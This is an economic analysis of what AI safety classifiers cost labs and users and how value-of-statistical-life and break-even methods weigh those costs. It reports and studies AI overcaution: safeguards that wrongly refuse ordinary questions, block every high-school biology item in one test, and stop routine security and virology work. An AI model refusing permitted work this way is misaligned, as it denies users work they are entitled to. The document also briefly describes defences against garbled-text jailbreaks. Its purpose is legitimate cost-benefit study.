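At a billion exchanges a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% means 500,000 refusals daily, and a rate of 0.38% means 3.8 million. The 0.38% rate is much less certain because it comes from a small sample.

If each wrong refusal takes two minutes of a user's time, valued at $30 an hour, it costs the user $1. Wrong refusals would then cost users about $183 million a year at the lower rate and $1.39 billion at the higher one. At the lower rate, they cost more than the 1% computing overhead if the average wrong refusal costs the user more than 55 cents. A lab whose classifier is already cheap to run should therefore probably work next on reducing wrong refusals.

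If each affected user met 25 refusals a day, half a million daily refusals would fall on only 20,000 people, but the product would be nearly useless to them. Each refusal would then do far more harm than the loss of two minutes, so a lab should record refusals per user as well as per exchange.

When a classifier sends a question to a weaker model, the price difference between the two models is a rough minimum for the user's loss. Fable 5 launched at twice the price of Opus 4.8, which took over blocked questions at the time, so someone who chose Fable presumably expected its answers to be worth at least the extra money. If users turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose another model. Anthropic charges for some refused requests, which is a loss to the customer but income to the lab, so an estimate of the loss to society should include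 only the wasted computation and time.

### Lost capability

Some safeguards, such as always-on steering, make answers worse without refusing any requests. One way to estimate the cost is to count retries. If a model succeeds on 80% of attempts and users retry until it does, the average task takes 1.25 attempts. If a safeguard lowers the success rate to 77%, the average rises to 1.30, an increase of 3.9%. For a lab with $10 billion of inference a year, that is about $390 million of extra computation, even if the safeguard itself uses none. This estimate is too low when users don't notice an error and rely on the answer.

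Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, measured refusals, capability and running costs together. They tested 11 published defences on six small open models. Another model judged whether each answer was a refusal, and the team also ran tests of mathematics, instruction following, health and law. The table gives results for Mistral 7B with four of the defences:

- PPL rejects text that a language model finds improbable.
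- Llama Guard is a separate model that checks the answer.
- Self-Defend has the model examine the request for harm before answering.
- SmoothLLM runs the model on several altered copies of the prompt.

| Defence | Unsafe requests accepted | Ordinary questions fully refused | School mathematics score | Health exam score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 2% | 55% | 42% |
| PPL | 27.5% | 43.3% | 55% | 42% |
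| Llama Guard | 25.5% | 2% | 55% | 14% |
| Self-Defend | 1% | 67.7% | 1% | 10% |
| SmoothLLM | 27.5% | 3.5% | 44% | 41% |

Self-Defend blocked almost everything unsafe on one model but made that model nearly useless. With the same defence, Llama 3.1 8B scored 81% on mathematics and refused only 4.4% of ordinary questions. A lab therefore can't assume that a defence will reduce its own model's usefulness by the same amount as another model's.

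In the paper's own tests, the rule-based filter PPL refused over 40% of ordinary questions on every model and stopped hardly any unsafe ones. The paper still recommends rule-based filters such as PPL as the safest default for general-purpose assistants because they preserve exam scores, a recommendation that is hard to reconcile with these results. However, the test understates the benefits of PPL and SmoothLLM, because both target attacks that add garbled text and the unsafe questions were plainly worded.

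Llama Guard probably lowered the health exam score by blocking answers, which were then marked wrong. It checks answers after the model has written them, so it can't have reduced the model's medical knowledge. A lab that counted the lower score as both lost capability and wrong refusals would count the same loss twice.

Processing each prompt repeatedly was the most expensive approach to run. SmoothLLM, which does this, increased delay and energy use by more than 400% on Llama 3.1 8B. If inference spending rose in proportion, the illustrative lab would pay another $40 billion a year. Frontier labs' trained classifiers cost far less, so these results are more useful for deciding what to measure than for forecasting a lab's costs.

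### The burden on biologists and security researchers

False positives in 2026 models were spread very unevenly across subjects. When Fable 5 launched in June, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that it fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in the company's index, mostly science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* also reports that Vals AI, another tester, got refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

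A blogger called seconds0 put 120 harmless exam questions to Fable 5 and found that the classifier blocked 43. It blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test is too small to show that the classifier blocks high-school biology more often than virology, but 15 blocks out of 15 would be unlikely if the true block rate for high-school biology were below about 80%.

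The August update helped students, patients and doctors more than professional biologists. Anthropic says Fable still hands over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professionals can't yet use it for biology research or drug development. Such research does overlap with dangerous work. Scientists developing a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and those who developed the blood-pressure drug captopril isolated toxic components of snake venom.

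A lab's false positive rate may not include blocked legitimate requests for dual-use content. Anthropic's classifier is meant to block such content, so it is working as designed when it blocks a legitimate virologist's request, even though the virologist loses the answer. A lab should therefore estimate how much legitimate work it blocks on purpose and include that among the safeguard's downsides.

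Security researchers have the same problem. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. Fable 5 blocks the "high-risk dual use" category, which includes penetration testing, bug bounties and exploit development, although Anthropic acknowledges that these are part of security professionals' daily work. As a safety margin, it also blocks a large fraction of the low-risk category, which includes scanning publicly accessible systems. Even the prohibited category contains techniques that defenders use regularly, such as evading detection software. Requests to fix known flaws, analyse logs or take malware apart to see how it works are meant to get through, but some trigger the classifier by mistake.

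Fallbacks also complicate research even when a scientist gets an answer. If some results come from Fable and others from a weaker model, the scientist may mistake a difference between the models for a real effect. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and any fallback.

Suppose blocking wastes an hour a week for each of 20,000 biologists, and each hour is worth $75. Over 50 weeks, the loss is $75 million. The real loss could be much greater if blocking delays a treatment. Anthropic says in *Claude accelerates protein design* that Claude can reduce the time and computational expertise that complex scientific tasks require, and blocked biologists lose those savings.

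### Exemptions for vetted users

A classifier usually can't determine from a request who sent it. For high-risk security work, Anthropic says the difference between legitimate and harmful use is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Vetting users provides that information, so a lab can interfere less with professionals' work without weakening the filter for everyone else.

Some users already had access to Anthropic models without the classifier restrictions in May 2025. The company's Life Sciences Verification Program now gives biologists access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards, though IntuitionLabs describes it as invite-only. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can apply for advanced cyber capabilities on several models. Such programmes probably suit large institutions better than students or independent researchers,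 who have less to show a vetting team.

An exemption also adds a risk of misuse or theft. Suppose it saves a biologist $3,750 a year and costs $250 in vetting and monitoring, for a net gain of $3,500. thezvi quotes Anthropic as saying that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, so one such event would cost at least $10 trillion. The exemption is then worthwhile only if it adds less than about a one-in-three-billion chance per year of causing such an event.

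Righetti's central estimate is that about one in 33 million science graduates would attempt an attack in a given year. If biologists with an exemption attempted attacks at the same rate, the exemption would be worthwhile only if it caused fewer than about 1% of their attempts to lead to a pandemic. Vetting that excluded nine in ten would-be attackers would raise that limit to about 12%. The calculation is crude, but it suggests that exemptions for work on contagious pathogens need strict vetting. An exemption for toxicologists can add more risk and still be worthwhile, because a poison doesn't spread from person to person.

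Labs can limit the added risk by exempting people only for the subjects they work on and by making exemptions expire. They should also keep monitoring exempt accounts, which Anthropic failed to do when it accidentally exempted its contractors.

### Customers who leave

The lab loses money when frustrated customers move to a less protected model. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz considers weak by the company's standards. He lists several likely reasons, including unpopular Opus models, a strong competitor, and problems with Fable's data retention, which helps a lab look for misuse. Because these reasons overlap, the revenue total doesn't show how much the safeguards slowed growth.

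When a safeguard drives customers away, the lab loses their revenue but saves the cost of the computing they would have used. Suppose safeguards drove away 0.5% of sales at the third-quarter rate, or about $336 million a year. If computing costs 55% of revenue, as it did for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, the lab would lose about $150 million a year. A lab could estimate its own loss by comparing how often customers leave after a wrong refusal with how often similar customers leave without one.

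### Fixed costs and falling costs

Development and upkeep cost about the same whether a lab has many users or few. With *F* for the fixed cost per year, *N* for the number of exchanges and *v* for the cost of each additional exchange:

average cost per exchange = *v* + *F* ÷ *N*

Suppose a safeguards team of 30 costs $30 million a year. For a lab that handles a billion exchanges a day, that adds less than a hundredth of a cent to each exchange. For a lab that handles a million, it adds about 8 cents, three times what the illustrative lab spends per exchange on running the model. A small lab may therefore do better to license a classifier than to build one.

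Growth quickly changes the balance between a safeguard's fixed cost and its computing overhead. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's half-year revenue rose from $1.16 billion to $16.3 billion in a year. If the number of exchanges with its models grew as fast, the same fixed cost would be spread over 14 times as many exchanges, while a constant computing overhead per exchange would cost 14 times as much in total.

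Human review grows with traffic unless the lab limits it. A monitor with a 1% false positive rate would produce 10 million false flags on a billion exchanges a day. Reading them all at five minutes each would take about 104,000 full-time staff. If the lab ranked the flags and read only the top 1,000 each day, it would need about ten people, costing about $1.2 million a year at $40 an hour.

Delaying a model until its safeguards are ready is a one-off cost, but it can exceed the cost of maintaining those safeguards for years. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise that by 10% (an illustrative figure), each week of delay would cost the company about $130 million in sales. Anthropic avoided this kind of cost by launching Fable 5 with a crude filter.

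Improving a safeguard can pay for itself quickly. For the illustrative lab, cutting compute overhead from 23.7% to 1% would save $2.27 billion a year, so a $100 million research project that achieved this cut would recover its cost in 16 days. Precision can also improve quickly, as in Anthropic's August biology update, which took only several weeks of work.

As models become more capable, a lab may spend less on running each check but still block more valuable work. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger cyber safety margin than earlier models, and it told Fortune in June that users might see more false positives as it adapted its classifiers to new threats.

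## What the value of a statistical life implies

Governments use the value of a statistical life (VSL) when deciding whether a pollution limit or a crash barrier is worth its cost. A lab can use it to weigh a safeguard's costs against the deaths it averts.

### From small payments to a value per life

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives a simple example in *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to lower their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. So:

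VSL = payment per person ÷ reduction in each person's risk = $100 ÷ 0.00001 = $10 million

Nobody in this example puts a price on a particular person's life. VSL doesn't measure what people would pay to escape certain death, which for most people would be everything they had. The EPA finds the term so misleading that it has proposed replacing it with "value of mortality risk", measured in dollars per one-in-a-million chance of death. In those units, a VSL of $10 million is $10.

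Economists can derive the same quantity from a person's preferences. Let π be the probability of dying this year, *w* the person's income and *u*(*w*) the wellbeing that income brings to someone who survives. If death counts as zero, expected wellbeing is (1 − π)*u*(*w*). Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, shows in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* how much extra income would exactly make up for a slightly higher risk. When π is small:

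VSL ≈ *u*(*w*) ÷ *u*′(*w*)

Here *u*′(*w*) is the wellbeing that one more dollar brings. An extra dollar matters less to rich people, so their VSL is higher. The VSL therefore partly measures income, which is a problem when a risk falls on both rich and poor countries.

### Wages, purchases and surveys

Wage studies compare the pay of jobs that differ in danger. If workers who face an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year earn $1,000 a year more than otherwise similar workers (both figures are illustrative), the implied VSL is $10 million. Finding similar workers is hard because dangerous jobs also differ from safer ones in skill, location and comfort. Other studies look at what people pay for smoke alarms or bike helmets, and surveys ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death.

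Shulman and Thornley note in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that US agencies estimate the value of a statistical life mainly from wage studies, while European agencies rely mainly on surveys. The EPA based its estimate on 26 studies, 21 of them about wages.

Both methods have weaknesses. Wage studies assume that workers know the risks and could find another job, and people who accept dangerous work may mind danger less than others do. Surveys can cover any risk, including a pandemic, but respondents don't have to pay what they say they would, and they often give similar amounts for risks of very different sizes.

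### Current figures

*HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the US Department of Health and Human Services' central VSL as $14.1 million for deaths averted in 2026, with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012, in an update to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) effective 20 March 2026. The EPA still recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts adjust to the year of their study. Shulman and Thornley put the adjusted figure at about $12.2 million for 2021.

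Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, uses a much lower value of £2,264,000 per fatal injury, in 2025 prices. Its *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, last updated on 13 November 2026, attributes £1,694,000 of this to the loss of life itself and the rest to costs such as lost output and administration. At an illustrative $1.30 to the pound, the total is $2.9 million, about a fifth of the HHS figure. Lower British incomes explain only part of the gap, and different methods probably explain the rest.

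Monetizing health benefits has become controversial in the United States. Feldscher (2026) reports in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the agency will stop calculating those benefits when it sets air pollution limits. The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* (2026) describes decades of broad agreement on VSL across administrations, and Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* calls the agency's arguments unsupported. The EPA's decision provides no new evidence about what people would pay for safety, so it gives a lab no reason to lower its VSL.

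Agencies generally apply one VSL to people of all ages. The US product safety regulator once proposed doubling the value for children, but a notice in the Federal Register (2026) withdrew the guidance that followed. HHS also publishes a value per year of life, $611,000 at a 3% discount rate. On that basis, a death that takes ten (discounted) years from someone's life counts as $6.1 million instead of $14.1 million. The choice between these methods could matter a lot for a pandemic, depending on whether it mainly killed the old or the young.

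### The break-even point

Suppose a safeguard costs *C* a year and lowers the yearly probability of some event by Δ*p*. If the event would kill *N* people, the safeguard averts Δ*p* × *N* expected deaths a year, and the benefit is that number times the VSL. The safeguard breaks even when the benefit equals the cost:

break-even Δ*p* = *C* ÷ (VSL × *N*)

With a VSL of $10 million, a $100 million safeguard must avert ten expected deaths a year. If it guards against an event that would kill a million people, it must cut the event's yearly probability by 1 in 100,000. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

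| VSL | Expected deaths a $100 million safeguard must avert each year | Equivalent cut in the yearly chance of a million-death event |
|---|---|---|
| $2.9 million (British figure, converted) | 34 | 1 in 29,000 |
| $6.6 million (HHS low) | 15 | 1 in 66,000 |
| $10 million (round figure) | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| $14.1 million (HHS central) | 7 | 1 in 141,000 |
| $21.5 million (HHS high) | 5 | 1 in 215,000 |

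Going from the lowest to the highest VSL changes the answer by a factor of about seven. The uncertainty about harm averted is much larger and could easily be a factor of 30, so a lab should not spend long choosing a VSL.

For the illustrative lab with $10 billion of inference spending, the cascade costs $313 million a year: $100 million in computing, $183 million in wrong refusals and $30 million in staff. At $10 million per life, it must avert about 31 expected deaths a year to justify that cost. That is only 0.2% of the 14,000 expected deaths in Righetti's scenario with AI coaching. If the true number of expected deaths were a hundred times lower, the cascade would have to avert 22% of them, which is far from certain because some blocked attackers would find help elsewhere.

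The lab now only has to judge whether the cascade averts more than 31 deaths, not estimate the exact number. Regulators use break-even analysis in much the same way when they can't estimate a benefit.

When a lab compares two safeguards, *C* is the difference in their costs, so the one that costs $6 million more a year must avert 0.6 more expected deaths a year to justify the extra cost.

Deaths that a safeguard causes also count. If a biology filter averts ten expected deaths in a year but delays by one week a treatment that would save 520 lives a year, the delay causes ten deaths and the filter saves no lives on balance.

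The value of users' time should come from the same kind of evidence. HHS values unpaid time at $20.27 an hour, the median after-tax wage. For paid work, it doubles the pre-tax wage to cover benefits and overheads, which gives about $49 an hour at the median wage. At these rates instead of $30 an hour, the cascade's wrong refusals would cost about $120 million a year if the lost time were all unpaid, or $300 million if it were all paid work.

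### Jones on what society should spend

The same reasoning can suggest how much a whole country should spend on AI safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models one representative person who divides income between consumption and safety for a period of, say, ten years. At the end of the period, AI may cause human extinction. If it doesn't, life goes on as normal. The probability of extinction depends on spending *x*:

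δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*)

δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how quickly spending removes that share. The person should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than the consumption it replaces.

In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1% and φ is a half. Jones sets α by assuming that spending one full year of GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The VSL is $10 million, or about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption, and future generations are given no weight. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

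| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Twenty years until the danger | 10.2% | 0.62% |
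| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew the main assumptions at random, with an initial risk between 0% and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and exactly zero in a third.

The zeros are informative. Spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar is, and Jones gives an approximate test for that:

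ξ × *T* × WTP > 1

ξ is the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, *T* is the number of years, and WTP is what the person would pay to remove all the removable risk, in years of income. In the baseline, a person's remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption by the time the danger arrives. Multiplying by a 1% risk, half of it removable, gives a WTP of 0.6. The left side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending pays. If the initial risk were 0.1%, the left side would be 0.3 and the best amount would be nothing at all.

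No experiment supports the value of ξ, the fraction of AI risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, so the 8.1% is an average over guesses. The conclusion that large spending is justified is more robust, because it holds across a wide range of those guesses. Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, but concedes there is little reason to think this amount was optimal. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put the minimum spending at 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

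These sums are almost too large to be useful to a lab. The illustrative cascade costs about 0.001% of US GDP, so it would fit easily within any budget Jones recommends, but so would a useless safeguard at the same price. The model treats all safety spending as a single good, so a lab can't use it to choose between a classifier, better security and more alignment research.

### Shulman and Thornley on ordinary cost-benefit analysis

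Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion without a model of the economy. They argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter.

The calculation starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17% chance of a disaster that kills 5 billion people or more, or about 1.85% per decade. An American's chance of dying in such a disaster is about 1% per decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

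Next, they list measures that the US government could fund for less than $400 billion over a decade, including vaccine research, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They assume that together these would reduce the chance of such a disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since the disaster would kill at least five in nine people, this reduction would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation then used, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If the benefit comes only after ten years and the discount rate is 7%, its present value is $646 billion, which is still more than the measures would cost.

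With less cautious inputs (a 0.5-point cut, an $11.8 million VSL and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. Valuing each year of healthy life at $100,000, instead of using a VSL, gives benefits of about $412 billion, so the measures barely pass a cost-benefit test.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the measures would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking the reader to imagine many worlds like ours and to agree that the measures would prevent a disaster in at least one in a thousand of them. On their cautious inputs, the measures break even at about 0.06 points, so the argument fails if the true effect is less than about 60% of what they assume. The AI measures on their list have more room for error. Shulman and Thornley estimate that these would cost up to $10 billion over the decade, and on the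 same inputs they would break even if they cut the risk by about 1 in 65,000.

### Risks that everyone shares

VSL studies measure what people would pay to protect themselves. An AI catastrophe would threaten everyone at once, and *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) questions whether the cost of such a catastrophe is simply the sum of the individual deaths.

Chevalier's evidence is government spending on asteroid defence. By a generous estimate, the United States had spent $3 billion, including on a 2022 mission that knocked a harmless asteroid off course. Chevalier guesses that this spending halved the risk to the US population, a reduction of 12 in a million over ten years. For 340 million people, that is about 4,000 expected lives saved at $0.75 million each, a tenth of the comparable value in Jones's model.

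The gap may have causes other than people caring less about dying together. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of American adults thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence, so low spending may reflect poor understanding of small probabilities. Countries may also be free-riding, since a country that deflects an asteroid protects every other country at no charge. Chevalier expects free-riding to be worse for AI, because unsafe development can also be profitable.

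AI labs have the same incentive. Jones told Gilson that their race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab reasons that slowing down alone would change little. What a lab or government currently spends on safety is therefore a poor guide to what safety is worth to the people at risk.

Because people care about each other's safety, reducing a shared risk might be worth more than the sum of what each person would pay to protect themselves. But people presumably also care about each other's money, and Shulman and Thornley point out that counting only their concern for safety would overstate what they want to spend.

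Adding up individual deaths seems reasonable for most misuse, which does not threaten extinction. An epidemic that killed a million people, for example, would leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive. The method is less reliable for a loss of control that might kill everyone.

### Risks too large or too small for the evidence

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from people's choices about risks of around 1 in 10,000. Jones multiplies a VSL of $10 million by a 1% risk of death and gets $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. People could in principle pay that over many years, but their payments can't keep rising in proportion to the risk, because they would run out of money.

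An illustrative calculation shows where the multiplication breaks down. Take someone with lifetime consumption of $2.24 million (40 years at $56,000), a VSL of $10 million and a utility function of the shape Jones uses. This person would pay about $96,000 to remove a 1% risk of death, close to the $100,000 from simple multiplication. For a 10% risk, the payment would be about $690,000 instead of $1 million, and for a 50% risk about $1.5 million instead of $5 million. VSL therefore works tolerably well for risks up to a few percent. (Jones's full model avoids the problem because it lets consumption fall as spending rises.)

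A single safeguard has the opposite problem, because it changes each person's risk too little for any wage study to detect how people value the change. If a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a million-death event by 1 in 100,000, the yearly risk of death for each of the world's 8 billion people falls by about 1 in 800 million. At $10 million per life, that is worth 1.25 cents a year per person, or $100 million a year in total. This calculation assumes that the price per unit of risk stays the same for such small changes, which is the natural assumption but could be wrong.

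### Lives in poorer countries

Most of the people a pandemic would kill live outside the United States, but Shulman and Thornley count only American lives in their main calculation. Counting everyone would raise the expected number of lives saved from 181,500 to 5 million.

Which VSL to use for those lives is less clear. HHS assumes that VSL rises in proportion to income, while the estimates Lashkari cites suggest that it rises somewhat more slowly. Under the HHS assumption, a country with a tenth of American income would have a VSL of $1.4 million. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* that figures for poorer countries rely on extrapolation and that more research is needed there. They also want analysts to show who gains and who loses, because VSL depends on income.

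A lower value of a statistical life makes some sense when a poor country spends its own money. If its citizens would rather have clean water than an expensive safety rule, forcing the rule on them would leave them worse off. This argument doesn't apply to an AI lab, because the people at risk don't pay for the classifier and wouldn't receive the money if the lab left it out. A lab that used local values would give less weight to preventing a person's death because that person is poor.

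The better rule is to use one value for everyone and test more than one level. If a lab replaced $14.1 million with an illustrative world figure of $4 million, the break-even number of deaths would rise by a factor of 3.5. If a safeguard passes at both levels, the decision to deploy it does not depend on which one the lab uses.

### Harm other than death

The break-even formula leaves out illness, lost output and damaged property. With *D* for the money value of all non-fatal damage from the event, it becomes:

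break-even Δ*p* = *C* ÷ (VSL × *N* + *D*)

*D* can be larger than the value of the lives lost. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, assuming 625,000 deaths. At $10 million each, the deaths account for about $6 trillion of that. Using the full estimate, cutting the yearly risk of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. A lab that counted only deaths would reject some safeguards whose benefits exceed their costs.

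Analysts often measure illness in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, which HHS values at $726,000. If a survivor lost a tenth of their quality of life for five years, the loss would be half a QALY, or about $363,000. British values are far lower and inconsistent. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) reports that the body that assesses treatments for the health service generally uses £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, while the health department uses £70,000 when it appraises policies. A lab should therefore test a wider range of values for illness than for deaths.

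For a cyber safeguard, *D* may be nearly the whole benefit. If an attack on a payment system would cost $5 billion and kill nobody, a $100 million safeguard must cut the attack's yearly probability by 2 percentage points to break even. That threshold is much harder to meet than 1 in 100,000, which is one reason a filter may make sense for biology but not for hacking.

Some damage has no obvious price. Lashkari asks about catastrophes that kill nobody, such as mass unemployment or a concentration of political power. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraisal, recommends that analysts report the benefit-cost ratio together with a description of any effects they can't price. A lab could do the same, since a made-up price for the loss of democracy would hide the judgement behind it.

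### Future generations and tiny probabilities

If extinction would also deprive a vast number of future people of their lives, its cost is far greater than 8 billion times the VSL. Jones finds that adding just one future generation the size of today's population raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

Shulman and Thornley advise governments not to rely on this argument. They note that many people don't think it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed, and that a policy based on the opposite view would require extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. They would instead count what today's citizens are willing to pay to benefit future generations. Even $5 per American would total $1.65 billion a year.

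Valuing lives this way gives strange results even if future people aren't counted. At $10 million per life, an event that killed all 8 billion people alive would cost $80,000 trillion. A $100 million safeguard would break even if it cut the yearly chance of that event by 1 in 800 million. No test could distinguish such an effect from zero, or from a slight increase in risk. Almost any safeguard would therefore pass a cost-benefit analysis, including two that worked against each other.

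The inputs are also unreliable at this scale. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and then uses a more cautious 1%. Lashkari lists biases that may affect such answers, including bias from how the questions are framed. Shulman and Thornley concede that in an earlier survey, small changes in wording had an implausibly large effect on the answers.

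Lashkari asks whether society should be averse to ambiguity, meaning that it would choose the action with the best result under the worst plausible probabilities. Whether this rule supports more safeguards depends on what is uncertain. It favours spending on them if the worst plausible case is a high risk that they could reduce, and saving the money if the worst plausible case is a high risk that they can't affect.

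A lab can avoid much of this by working out which events account for a safeguard's benefit. Shulman and Thornley do so for pandemics, and find that the benefits of their proposals cover the costs even when counting only events about as bad as Covid-19, which have happened about once a century. If a safeguard's benefits cover its costs when counting only events that kill 10,000 or a million people, the case for it is solid, and the chance that it also prevents extinction is an additional benefit. A safeguard whose benefits cover its costs only when an extinction scenario is included needs direct evidence that it would work in that scenario.

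### Would the money save more lives elsewhere?

At a VSL of $10 million, a safeguard that costs $100 million breaks even if it averts ten expected deaths. The best global health charities can save a life for roughly $5,000, and at that price the same money would save 20,000 people. On this view, a VSL of $10 million justifies wasteful spending, because the money could save far more lives elsewhere.

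The objection is strong as advice to a philanthropist. It also has some force against Jones, because a government that really had 1% of GDP to spend on saving lives would have to consider malaria as well as AI. But a lab is in a different position from a donor, because it creates a risk for people who have not agreed to it and earns money from the product that creates that risk. A chemical company can't justify leaving a valve unrepaired by saying the money would do more good if spent on mosquito nets. In practice, a lab that dropped its classifier would most likely keep the savings or cut its prices rather than donate the money.

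Jones's conclusion supports this reply. He writes that the labs' actions have huge externalities, meaning effects on people outside the transaction, and suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research. VSL suits this situation because it estimates how much the people at risk would pay to be safer. If anything, it may be too low, since people usually demand more money to accept a new risk than they would pay to remove an existing one.

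The reply is weaker when the lab adds little to the risk. If a blocked attacker could get equally good help from a free model, the lab is closer to a bystander than to the owner of the faulty valve, and spending $100 million to stop that attacker looks more like charity. The reply is strongest when the lab's own agent causes the harm, because no one else would have caused it.

The objection also remains useful for allocating the lab's safety budget. If spending $100 million on a classifier would avert 10 expected deaths, and spending it on better protection for the model's weights would avert 50, the lab should protect the weights first, even though the classifier breaks even.

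## How regulators decide when a safety measure is worth its cost

Regulators often have to decide whether to require protection against a disaster that may never happen. Their rules differ mainly in how far a measure's cost may exceed its benefit, and in who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is poor.

### Net benefit under Circular A-4

US agencies follow Circular A-4, guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). An agency must explain why it needs a rule, compare the rule with alternatives, and estimate the benefits and costs of each, in dollars where possible. Executive orders direct it to choose the approach with the greatest net benefit, as far as the law allows.

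The version of Circular A-4 in force in 2026 dates from 2003. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* explains that a 2023 revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024 until OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the old text. The 2003 version recommends discount rates of 3% and 7%, while the 2023 version used 2%. At 7%, a death averted in 30 years counts as 0.13 of a death averted today, and at 2% it counts as 0.55. The choice of discount rate matters little for a classifier, which costs money and averts harm in the same year.

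Most agencies still put money values on health, as the 2026 figures from the health and transportation departments show. The main exception is the EPA, which has stopped doing so only for two air pollutants, fine particles and ozone. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026) dates the decision to a rule on gas turbines that the agency released on 12 January. The EPA argued that its earlier estimates gave "a false sense of precision", as Resources for the Future quotes it, and says it will resume monetising these effects once its models meet "rigorous" standards. A spokesperson told reporters that the agency still considers health effects it doesn't monetise, according to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026).

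When a benefit is uncertain, publishing a range is better than publishing nothing. Under the previous administration, the EPA estimated that a proposed limit on fine particles would bring up to $77 of health benefits for every dollar spent, Newsday reports. Even if that upper figure were 50 times too high, the benefits would still exceed the costs. A lab could easily leave out a safeguard's benefits and count only its costs, because it knows its computing bill closely but might be wrong about the harm averted by a factor of 30.

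### Body scanners and the break-even test

When an agency can't value most of a rule's benefits, OMB recommends a break-even analysis. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens US air passengers, used one for its body scanners. TSA could not estimate how many attacks the scanners would prevent, so its *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016) calculates how many they would have to prevent to justify their cost.

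The scanners cost $204.57 million a year. TSA imagined a bomber destroying a plane and killing everyone aboard, valued each death at $9.1 million, and added the price of the aircraft and the emergency response. The loss came to about $1.08 billion for a Boeing 737-700, so the scanners would break even if they prevented one such attack every 5.25 years. They would need to prevent only one every 23.5 years if the plane were an Airbus A380, which carries far more people.

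An attack counts towards the total only if it would have succeeded without the scanners. TSA lists four plots between 2001 and 2012 as evidence of the threat. In two of them, a man boarded a plane in Europe wearing a bomb that failed. Scanners at American airports could not have stopped either man. This record gives little support to the idea that scanners prevent a successful bombing every five years. Deterrence might account for some of the gap, since TSA can't count plots that nobody attempted. The calculation also omits wider economic damage, such as losses from people being afraid to fly. If that made an attack on a 737-700 ten times as costly (an illustrative figure), preventing one attack every 52 years would be enough to justify the scanners' cost.

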